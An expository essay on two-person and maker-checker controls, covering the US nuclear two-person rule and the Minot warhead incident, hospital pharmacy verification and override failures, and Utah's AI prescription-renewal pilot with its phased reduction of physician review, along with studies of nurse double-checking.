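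Forbidding the maker and checker to talk would probably reduce collusion further, but it would make honest mistakes harder to catch, because a checker who sees an odd amount often needs to ask the maker what it is for. Recording the checker's first decision before they talk would keep any initial objection on record while still letting the checker ask.

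## The two-person rule for United States nuclear weapons

The US military requires two qualified people to be present while anyone works on a nuclear weapon. The second person checks the work as it happens because an unauthorized act may be impossible to undo, whereas a bank that discovers a bad payment afterwards can try to get the money back.

### Who can serve as the second person

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon. Both must understand the safety and security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure in the task.

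The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) has a more detailed version. ("Surety" is the military's word for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons.) Each team member must be certified under a reliability program, which vets people for trustworthiness and monitors them for as long as they hold the job. They must also have completed nuclear training, know the task's requirements, be assigned to perform it, and be able to "promptly detect" a wrong act.

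The last requirement excludes even a trustworthy colleague from another trade who can't tell a correct connection from a wrong one. By the same standard, a user who can't read the command an AI agent wants to run would not qualify to approve it. The two-person rule also bars two people who both have only interim certification from working as a pair.

The rule applies in no-lone zones, areas where nobody may be alone with a weapon or one of its critical components. An unqualified visitor, such as an electrician, may enter only with an escort of two people who can both recognize a wrong act. The person controlling the entrance can't also be a member of the team inside. Team members must stop a wrong act immediately, report it, and stay until someone relieves them or they have secured the weapon.

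A violation occurs when a lone person in a no-lone zone has had the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon, even if that person did nothing. Team members may briefly lose sight of each other when constant observation would be unsafe or impossible. Someone may use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon. Because opportunity alone counts as a violation, supervisors can find and correct lapses before any harm occurs.

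People may depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens their safety or the weapon's security, but the unit must report what happened. War exercises don't count as emergencies. Even in an emergency, the Department of Defense forbids using the weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) said the rule's purpose was to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" perform a wrong act. The current purpose is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act, which is less ambitious but more realistic, since two people can both look away.

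### Two keys and two launch centers

The rule developed in the late 1950s and the 1960s. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, published *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*. They considered both accidents and what a disturbed or disobedient individual might do, and the safeguards they proposed included coded locks on the weapons. The rule follows similar reasoning, but it is safer to call the study an influence than the origin.

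Missile launch centers also enforce the rule physically, with two launch keys that one person cannot reach at once. According to Wellerstein's *Two-man rule* (2018), the keys must turn within a short interval of each other.

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires checks both within and between launch centers for the Minuteman III, the missile now in American silos. Two officers must be on duty in each launch center, and both must authenticate an order before sending a launch command. At least two centers must also be able to monitor each missile and block its launch. If only one center sends a launch command, a timer delays the launch for at least 30 minutes so that other crews can notice and cancel it. Commands from two centers launch the missile without that delay.

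The other centers can therefore veto a launch, but if none does so before the timer runs out, one center's command takes effect. Payment software instead holds a payment until a second person releases it. Allowing a launch without a second center's approval makes sense for a weapon that has to work after an attack has destroyed some of the launch centers. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) calls the underlying tension the "usability paradox": an enemy must believe that the weapons are ready for rapid use, but no individual or mechanical fault should be able to set them off.

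In peacetime, if only one center can still monitor and block the missiles, its crew must remove the launch codes. Without a second center, the remaining one can still stop a launch but can no longer start one.

One of the two officers may normally sleep on duty. Both must be awake when the container of authentication materials is unlocked, when the blast door is not secured, or when most kinds of visitor are present. At other times, locks and numbered seals protect the equipment, and a two-person team inspects the seals at every crew change or at least every 24 hours. The rules thus require both officers to be awake only when one person could do the most damage.

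Locks also help when the people on guard fail to keep watch. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that missile crew members fell asleep in a rest area while they were supposed to be watching a container of launch codes. The container stayed locked, only the crew knew the combinations, and the codes were already out of date.

### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under one wing that nobody on board knew were there. *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, traces the mistake to a change of plan.

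The Air Force was moving cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. A B-52 carried twelve missiles, six on a pylon under each wing. Munitions staff at Minot chose two pylons for the flight, then replaced one with another whose components were closer to expiring. They changed the movement plan but not the internal documents that crews used for daily work, which still listed the original pylon. The missiles on that pylon still contained warheads.

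Minot stored missiles with and without warheads in the same building, and they looked alike from outside. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes*, a crew member could easily tell them apart by shining a flashlight through a window in the missile, where a stencil identified a nuclear warhead. The Defense Science Board lists four groups that should have checked the missiles before takeoff.

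| Group | Required check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout crew, which opens the storage building | Verify every payload before other work starts | Did not verify properly and missed the warheads |
| Convoy crew, which tows the missiles | Verify the payloads before leaving | Began connecting the trailer during the first check and never verified the payloads |
| Aircraft crew chief | Verify the payloads before accepting them | Accepted them unchecked |
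| Aircrew | Check each missile on both pylons | Looked at one missile, on the pylon without warheads |

The crew chief's duty to check the missiles is disputed. *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012) found that no technical order required the crew chief to check them on a flight that everyone expected to be non-nuclear. Local procedure called for the crew chief's signature, but the crew chief had no training in nuclear weapons. At Barksdale, a load team chief who knew about nuclear weapons would have signed instead.

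More people could have stopped the flight. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, published as *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), Senator Carl Levin listed failures, and an Air Force general called the list "pretty accurate". A deputy maintenance chief had noticed that the pylon did not match the one on the plan but never told a supervisor. The munitions scheduling office gave permission to move the pylon without verifying its status. The officer who investigated the incident agreed that about 25 people had failed in some duty.

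After landing, the aircraft stood unguarded for nine hours. Then a crew at Barksdale came to take the missiles to storage, followed its checklist, looked through the missiles' windows and found the warheads. By then, the warheads had been missing for more than 36 hours without anyone noticing.

The Citibank reviewers looked at the entry but misunderstood it, whereas the Minot crews would have found the warheads with one look at the right missile. The crews were mostly giving formal approval, passing the missiles along because the paperwork and the previous crew had led them to expect no warheads.

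Because the crews did not think they had nuclear weapons, the two-person rule and the extra flight-line guards that apply to such weapons were not in place either. Several people were around the missiles at most stages, but a second person doesn't help much if both are wrong about what they are handling. The payload check was supposed to prevent this mistake, so the same checklist applied whatever the crew believed was inside.

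### How the checks became a formality

The U.S. Air Force told reporters in October 2007 that the incident was isolated. The Defense Science Board concluded that the problems had developed over more than a decade, and its account of the procedures supports that conclusion.

The first check of the storage building should have taken about 45 minutes, and nobody was supposed to do anything else until it was over. To save time, crews had begun preparing the trailer during the check. Staff had once put placards on several sides of pylons that had no warheads and set orange cones around them. By 2007, staff at Minot marked these pylons with only a single sheet of paper, placed somewhere on the pylon.

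Crews had also once compared serial numbers and signed a form each time missiles changed hands. The Air Force dropped this practice for bomber weapons but kept it for the warheads of land-based missiles, which regularly leave the base. The checklists still required crews to "verify" the payload, but some of the other crews the Board interviewed did not think this meant a physical check.

Each change saved work and probably seemed harmless, because the missiles on these flights were supposed to carry no warheads. A crew that looked through the window would nearly always have seen what it expected. The people at Barksdale presumably expected the same, but they looked anyway, which suggests the check itself was sound.

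Inspections had not revealed the decline. Senator Bill Nelson observed at the hearing that Minot usually received favorable reports. An Air Force review found that units could know of an inspection as much as 18 months ahead and often chose their best people for it. Such inspections measure how well a unit can perform when it prepares, but are much less informative about its everyday performance. The review recommended considering inspections with little or no notice.

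Investigators also blamed a wider loss of interest in the nuclear mission after the Cold War. Bombers no longer stood on nuclear alert, their crews were busy with conventional wars, and training in nuclear procedures became less frequent. Spencer and colleagues add that commanders told some airmen they were in a "sunset business". These explanations are plausible but hard to test, because the same decline affected many units that never lost track of a warhead.

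The Board recommended bringing back the signed record of serial numbers and storing nuclear weapons separately from everything else. The record would require each crew to check its missile against a document. Separate storage would help even if a crew was careless, because a missile taken from the non-nuclear building should have no warhead in it.

### The exam answers at Malmstrom

The two-person rule assumes that each person would object to the other's misconduct. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a monthly proficiency test. It first identified 34 officers who had either shared answers or known about the cheating and not reported it. By the end of the month it had suspended 92, nearly half the launch officers at the base.

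The cheating does not appear to have involved any unauthorized act on a weapon. But these officers sat in pairs in the launch centers and were supposed to report each other's violations, and many instead accepted a breach that their colleagues also accepted. Many officers at Malmstrom seem not to have objected at all, whereas in Schikora's bribery experiment an official who first objected often gave in to the other.

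The pressure came partly from how the Air Force used the test. The pass mark was 90 percent, but Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said officers felt they needed perfect scores to win promotion. Helping a colleague with a test may have seemed more like loyalty than dishonesty. An officer who shares answers might still stop a colleague from tampering with launch equipment, so the case is weak evidence about how crews would respond to sabotage. It is better evidence that certification can become unreliable, because the tests were meant to show that each officer knew the work well enough to notice a mistake.

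### Can more guards mean less security?

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that adding guards at nuclear sites can make them less secure. Guards may all fail for the same reason, and any new guard could be an insider who helps attackers. Guards may also leave the work to one another, as people sometimes do in laboratory experiments. Managers who feel safer with extra guards may take more risks.

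The danger from insiders depends on how many people have access and how many of them must cooperate to do damage. Suppose each person with access has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. If one corrupt person can do the damage alone, the risk is 1 percent when one person has access and about 9.6 percent when ten do. If it takes two, the risk is 0.01 percent with a team of two and about 0.43 percent if any two out of ten can work together.

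A second person therefore greatly reduces the danger from a lone insider, but giving more people access brings some of that danger back. Consistent with this reasoning, the Department of Defense manual requires at least two people but also instructs units to use no more than the operation needs.

Minot fits Sagan's point about common failures, since one wrong belief caused several checks to fail. Shirking may also have contributed, because each crew knew that others were supposed to look. However, the investigations do not show whether anyone skipped a check for that reason. On overconfidence, the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear* criticizes a new commander at Minot who was ready to guarantee that no such breach would happen again.

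The case for redundancy is that one check's failure rarely guarantees that the others will fail too. The crew at Barksdale did a check that others had skipped and found the warheads. More guards should also help against an outside attack, where numbers matter and most guards are loyal. Sagan's argument is therefore a reason to ask what a new guard or checker would do differently from existing ones, but it gives little support for simply removing checks.

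Before a simulated missile launch, the U.S. Air Force requires a "last-look" inspection by a two-person team whose members did not prepare the silo. They must physically confirm, among other things, that the maintenance team has disconnected the first-stage ignition cable. Because the inspectors did not do the original work and they examine the equipment itself, they are less likely to repeat the maintenance team's mistakes.

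### The president's order

The two-person rule covers the people who handle and launch the weapons, but not the decision to use them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike and does not need the agreement of military advisers or Congress. Officers should refuse an illegal order, but the president's order is valid without a second official's consent.

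The launch crew's check does not fill this gap. Both officers confirm that the order is authentic. They do not review whether the strike is wise, and they have neither the information nor the time to do so. A reckless order from the president would therefore pass their check.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment that one person deciding alone would satisfy.

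## Pharmacists' verification of medication orders

A hospital pharmacist has to judge the content of a medication order and can refuse to release the drug, whereas a missile crew only authenticates a launch order. Pharmacies also check whether the technician has packed the right drug, and researchers have measured how accurate that check is more thoroughly than any bank has measured its payment approvals.

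### From the prescriber to the patient

The National Academies' *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) divides the use of medicines into stages, including prescribing, dispensing, giving the drug and monitoring its effect. In a hospital with electronic orders, the steps up to the bedside usually look like this:

| Step | Who does it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Order entry | Prescriber, usually a doctor | Choosing the drug, dose and timing |
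| Automated warnings | Software | Comparing the order with recorded allergies, other drugs and dose limits |
| Order verification | Pharmacist | Reviewing the dose, interactions and reason for the drug |
| Filling | Technician | Taking the drug from stock and packing it |
| Product check | Pharmacist or trained technician | Comparing the packed drug with the order |

Order verification is the authorizing step, because the pharmacy does not normally release a drug until the order has been verified. The prescriber is the maker and the pharmacist is the checker. At the product check, the technician is the maker.

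The pharmacist sees the prescriber's order before forming a judgment, so order verification is a primed check. But the pharmacist may have evidence that the prescriber overlooked. Another doctor may have ordered a drug that interacts with this one, or a new blood test may show that the patient's kidneys are failing. A pharmacist can work out a suitable dose from the patient's weight and test results before comparing it with the order, which makes that part of the check nearly independent. However, the pharmacist usually hasn't met the patient, and many orders don't state the reason for the drug, so a normal dose of a common drug can look fine even if the doctor ordered it for the wrong person.

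### How much the checks catch

Cina, Gandhi and colleagues (2006) studied the product check in *How Many Hospital Pharmacy Medication Dispensing Errors Go Undetected?* Over seven months, observers at an academic hospital watched the dispensing of 140,755 doses that technicians had filled. They found errors in 5,075, or 3.6 percent. Pharmacists caught 79 percent of these, leaving undetected errors in about 0.75 percent of all doses.

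A panel of physicians judged that 23.5 percent of the missed errors, or about 250, could have harmed a patient. About 70 of these were serious and two were life-threatening. Two thirds of the doses went to restock dispensing cabinets on the wards, a repetitive job. Error rates were lower for controlled drugs and for first doses, which technicians fill in smaller numbers.

The observers recorded errors whether or not the pharmacist noticed them, so 79 percent is a detection rate. Many other studies report accuracy, which is easier to misread. *Tech-Check-Tech* (Adams, Martin and Stolpe, 2011) reviewed 11 studies in which specially trained technicians did the final check in place of pharmacists. The technicians averaged 99.6 percent accuracy and the pharmacists 99.3 percent.

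Accuracy counts every correct dose that passes, so a checker who passed every dose without looking would score 96.4 percent. Cina's pharmacists would score about 99.25 percent. The comparison of technicians with pharmacists still suggests that trained technicians do the product check about as well. It doesn't show that they could verify orders, which takes knowledge of the patient and the drug.

Researchers usually measure order verification by counting interventions, the cases in which a pharmacist questions or corrects an order. In the EQUIP study by Dornan and colleagues (2009), pharmacists at 19 hospitals in north-west England recorded 11,077 prescribing errors in 124,260 orders, or 8.9 per 100. Fewer than 2 percent of these errors were potentially lethal. The pharmacists stopped many bad orders, but nobody counted the ones they missed.

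In *Nature of dispensing errors in selected hospitals providing free healthcare*, a study of three Sri Lankan hospitals, research pharmacists found 3,507 prescribing errors that the hospitals' own pharmacists had let through. All but 80 were faults that posed no immediate harm, such as missing details on the prescription. The hospital pharmacists had probably noticed many of these and decided they weren't worth calling the prescriber about. They had also missed 18 clinically significant drug interactions.

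A pharmacist may do more good by advising doctors before they write an order than by checking it afterward. Leape and colleagues (1999) had a pharmacist join the doctors' rounds in a Boston intensive care unit and advise them while they were still deciding what to order. Preventable harm from drug orders fell from 10.4 to 3.5 cases per 1,000 patient-days, and the doctors accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations. But a pharmacist who has helped to choose a drug can no longer check that choice independently.

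### Dismissed warnings

Prescribers override most automated warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) counted 7,098 interaction warnings from 92,272 inpatient orders at one hospital, and physicians overrode 92 percent of them. In the earlier studies it cites, the rate ranged from 58 to 96 percent.

Many warnings are wrong or irrelevant, so a high override rate doesn't prove carelessness. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a warning meant for hospital admissions that also appeared when outpatient staff opened a patient's record, and the staff were right to dismiss it. But repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) points out, and the clinician may then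 dismiss a warning that matters.

Reviewers have to look at each patient's case to tell justified overrides of warnings from mistakes. Nanji and colleagues (2018) did this for hospital inpatients. Prescribers had overridden 73 percent of warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60 percent of overrides were appropriate across all the types of warning studied, but only about 2 percent were appropriate for warnings to change a drug because of poor kidney function.

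In intensive care, Wong and colleagues (2018) judged 82 percent of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

A doctor can be right to override a warning without having read it. If 82 percent of warnings deserve dismissal, a doctor who dismisses all of them unread will be right 82 percent of the time. A better test of attention is whether doctors accept justified warnings more often than unjustified ones, so researchers must also examine the warnings that doctors accepted.

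### The override at Vanderbilt

Many hospital wards keep drugs in computer-controlled dispensing cabinets. A nurse can normally take out only the drugs on the patient's profile, a list of orders that a pharmacist has verified. An override lets the nurse take a drug that isn't on the profile. Hospitals need overrides because a patient who has stopped breathing can't wait for a pharmacist to verify an order.

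On 26 December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to fetch the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a claustrophobic 75-year-old patient who was about to have a scan. Vaught was also training a new nurse. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, the two were talking about another task while Vaught used the medication cabinet.

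Vaught didn't see Versed on the profile, where it appeared under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override, typed "VE" and chose the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those needed for breathing. Murphey died the next day.

Vaught had several more chances to notice the mistake. Vecuronium is a powder and Versed is a liquid. According to PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, Vaught noticed the powder and turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions, but never read the name on the front. ECRI's *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors* adds that both the vial and the cabinet's screen had visible warnings. The hospital listed drugs like vecuronium as high-alert but had no special precautions for taking one by override.

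A pharmacist had presumably verified the order for Versed, since it was on the profile. But nobody had ordered vecuronium, so no pharmacist had considered whether Murphey should have it. The override let the nurse take a different drug from the one the pharmacist had approved.

Murphey's scan was not an emergency, and overrides at Vanderbilt seem to have become a way around ordinary delays. The hospital had technical problems with its cabinets in 2017, although its medication safety officer testified that these problems had ended weeks before Murphey's death. Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses used overrides every day, even to get a bag of fluids. Nurses who have relied on overrides for months because of a software fault may keep using them after the fault is fixed.

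Like Vanderbilt, a hospital in Columbus, Ohio, had weak control over this route. Federal inspectors faulted it for failing to stop staff from overriding warnings and bypassing the pharmacist's prior approval to get large doses of drugs that act on the nervous system. The failure affected all 27 patients whose records the inspectors reviewed.

The nuclear two-person rule also allows emergency exceptions, but the unit has to report each one. A hospital can similarly have a pharmacist review every override afterwards, and limit overrides to drugs that patients may need within minutes. That limit wouldn't always exclude vecuronium, which doctors sometimes need urgently to insert a breathing tube. The hospital could store such drugs apart from the others or have a second nurse check them at the bedside.

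In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge later imposed three years' probation. ECRI, a patient-safety organization, had opposed criminal charges, arguing that they would lead staff to hide errors. If nurses fear prosecution, hospitals will hear about fewer mistaken overrides and find it harder to tell when overrides meant for emergencies have become routine.

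### AI-drafted directions at Amazon Pharmacy

By 2024 Amazon Pharmacy was using AI as a maker, to write the directions that tell patients how to take a drug. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, called MEDIC. A language model trained on 1,000 expert-labelled directions picks out details such as the dose and frequency from the prescriber's text. Software then uses pharmacy rules to assemble these details into a full sentence, which pharmacy staff check.

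During a live trial, near misses, which are errors that staff caught before they reached the patient, fell by 33 percent. The number would also fall if automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, led staff to catch fewer errors in the drafts. A separate test on 1,200 prescriptions that experts had reviewed avoids this problem. Two other AI systems produced 1.5 and 4.4 times as many near misses as MEDIC, so MEDIC's drafts were better, but this doesn't show how closely staff read them.

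AI can also help the checker. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested a language model as an aid to finding medication errors in 16 specialties. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026) reports that a language model and a human reviewer together detected significantly more errors than either did alone. This would be expected if the two tend to miss different errors.

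### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system built by Doctronic proposes renewals of existing prescriptions. The system verifies the patient's identity and current prescription, and asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs. It then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

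The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians still review every renewal, but only after it has gone to the pharmacy. After that, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

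Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) instead reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed agreement did not require this, but the state later adopted a similar rule. According to the October 2026 version of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now moves to the second phase separately, after it reaches 250 prescriptions, the company meets its benchmarks, and the office approves the move.

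The new rule is a clear improvement. The pilot began with 191 drugs, so 250 patients with one renewal each would have given physicians little more than one case per drug. Even 250 cases in a group are too few to rule out rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 78 percent chance of seeing none in 250.

Utah's other prescribing pilots have different conditions for when prescriptions no longer need review before they are issued. Legion Health's pilot renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, and Nolla Health's writes new prescriptions for acne.

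| Pilot | Review before issue | When it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | One physician reviews each renewal | After 250 prescriptions in a medication group, if the company meets its benchmarks and the state approves |
| Legion Health | One physician reviews each of the first 250 requests | When physicians agree with the AI in more than 98% of cases |
| Nolla Health | Two independent physicians approve each prescription | After hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops |

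Doctronic's signed agreement also lists how often physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark, but sets no pass mark. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of these recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9 percent the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI referred the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician, who found the referral too cautious in 31 percent of them.

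A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. The second review could raise this figure but not lower it, because it covered the first physician's objections and not the approvals. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, this is a polyarchy, in which one acceptance is enough.

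The physicians also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known there was a reason to object.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. This is a good result for Doctronic, but it makes a very high pass mark harder to interpret. If physicians disagree with each other in nearly a tenth of cases, a reviewer who agrees with an AI 98 percent of the time may be deferring to it. Legion's pass mark isn't necessarily a sign of deference, though, because its narrower list of drugs could make agreement easier.

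The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent evaluation. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. A physician still had to approve every renewal then, so this safety record reflects the AI's work combined with physicians' review.

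In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was reviewing every refill. That was a fair answer for the first phase, but the pilot is meant to find out whether this review can end.

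In the second phase, the prescription will still carry a physician's name, but the physician may not have read it before the patient takes the drug. The agreement protects physicians from state discipline merely for being the named prescriber. The pharmacist will then be the first person who can stop a bad renewal. The agreement requires Doctronic to label AI-generated renewals so that pharmacists can recognize them, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one of the company's physicians.

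In October 2026 Utah approved three more health pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

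## Double-checking medicines at the bedside: what the studies found

After a pharmacist verifies an order, a nurse prepares the dose and gives it to the patient. For many high-risk drugs, hospitals require a second nurse to confirm the drug, dose, patient and route first. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) argues against making this check mandatory. It reports that early accounts of the practice come from the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineers.

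Hospitals differ on which drugs need double-checking. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, compared the written policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All required a second check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, which are also harder to steal when a second nurse is involved. About 78 percent required one for children's medicines and 77 percent for intravenous medicines.

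### One dose, checked two ways

Suppose a doctor orders 0.1 mg of morphine per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kg. The dose is 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 mg. The ampoule contains 10 mg per ml, so the nurse should draw up 1.2 ÷ 10 = 0.12 ml. Instead, the nurse confuses milligrams with millilitres and draws up 1.2 ml, ten times the ordered dose.

In a primed check, the first nurse holds out the syringe and says, "That's 1.2 of morphine, can you check it?" The second nurse sees 1.2 ml on the syringe, finds 1.2 in the calculation and agrees. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the order, works out 0.12 ml and only then looks at the syringe. The two amounts don't match, so the nurses have to find out why.

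An independent check can still fail. If someone recorded the child's weight in pounds, the chart will show 26, and both nurses will calculate 2.6 mg. *Independent Double Checks* (2019), guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), separates errors that arise within one person, such as a miscalculation, from those that arise from the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. A second nurse will rarely repeat the first kind but can easily repeat the second.

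Of the 82 English policies, 63 percent required the check to be independent, but only 26 percent explained how to do this or why it matters. One policy requires the second person to "not confirm the first person's answer until after they have performed the calculation". A medication safety officer told Halligan and colleagues that many nurses probably ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

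### Nine wards in Sydney

Westbrook and colleagues studied double-checking on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, and recorded what each nurse gave and how any second nurse checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses a second nurse had checked then compared these records with the patients' charts. An error was any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing.

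Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses. Under the policy, the nurses were not supposed to share details with each other beforehand, and a flow chart set out each nurse's part.

| What the nurses did | Doses requiring a check | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses did nearly all the required checks, but hardly ever independently, as required. The researchers therefore combined independent checks with primed ones, and they counted an incomplete check as no check. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a check and 71 per 100 without. After adjustment for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a check, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher.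 Severity showed no clear difference either. Most errors were minor, and 11 to 13 percent were potentially moderate or serious, with or without a double check, according to Macquarie University's *Errors in administration of medicine*.

The interval is wide, partly because only 231 doses lacked a full check, so primed checks may still have a modest benefit. The study gives almost no evidence about independent checks, because the observers saw only 43 among 5,140 doses.

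For the other 1,577 doses, mostly lower-risk medicines such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, policy let the nurse decide whether to ask for a second check. Nurses asked for one 416 times. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for those without a second check, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29 percent lower. The difference seemed to come from dose errors, which occurred at a rate of 17.3 per 100 doses with a second check and 29.0 without.

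Only seven of these 416 checks were independent, so priming can't fully explain why the required checks did so little. A nurse who asks for a check voluntarily may have a particular doubt, which gives the second nurse something to look for. However, nurses asked more often when they weren't multitasking, and they may have been more careful with those doses anyway. The adjustment reduces this problem but can't remove it.

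The required checks also took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes each. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day, at a cost of A$2.7 million a year.

### Thirteen earlier studies

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, including Westbrook, reviewed 13 studies of double-checking in hospitals in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020). Nurses did the required checks for 52 to 97 percent of doses. Only three studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, and none measured harm to patients. The reviewers found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking led to fewer errors or less harm than single-checking.

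Nurses can have a high overall rate of adherence and still often skip an important step. At one British children's hospital, researchers watched nurses give 2,000 doses. The nurses double-checked 11 of the 15 steps at least 90 percent of the time, but the dose calculation only 30 percent of the time. Double-checking that step would have revealed the mistake in the morphine example.

Many of the studies also measured errors badly. Five relied at least partly on staff reports, which miss most errors. One of these counted errors in double-checked insulin doses from anonymous self-reports, but counted errors in single-checked doses from a search of medical records. The double-checked doses could therefore appear safer even if nurses made as many mistakes with them.

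Koyama and colleagues rated three studies as good. One reported only adherence to double-checking. Another, from a Finnish hospital, found 56 percent lower odds of an error when nurses double-checked, although it was observational, like the Sydney study. The third was a randomized simulation.

### Planted errors

In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to give a simulated patient either a drug that required a double check or one that required a single check. The researchers planted a wrong dose and a vial of the wrong drug.

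| Planted error | Detected with single check | Detected with double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% |

Nurses can detect a wrong vial by reading the label, but they have to redo the calculation to detect a wrong dose. Two thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the dose error. In some pairs, the second nurse made matters worse by reassuring or hurrying the first nurse, who had voiced a concern.

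The second nurse may not account for the whole difference. Koyama and colleagues point out that the double-checked drug was insulin and the single-checked one was midazolam, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the rule. If one nurse detects 9 percent of dose errors, two independent nurses should detect about 17 percent (1 − 0.91²), but the pairs detected 33 percent. There were only seven pairs, so chance could also explain the higher figure. Independent checks found more of both errors than primed checks did, but this comparison is less reliable because the random assignment was between single and double checks.

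In March 2026 Westbrook and colleagues published a larger randomized simulation that compared single checks with independent double checks. Working in pairs, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals did both kinds of check in random order. They had 640 opportunities to detect a planted error.

| Nurses | Detected with single check | Detected with independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
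| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The decline among the less experienced nurses could easily be due to chance, but the improvement among the experienced ones is too large to dismiss as chance.

If the two nurses' misses had been independent, pairs should have detected about 89 percent of the errors. Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence predicts 77.5 percent, almost exactly the rate observed. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that forbidding nurses to share answers doesn't make their errors independent.

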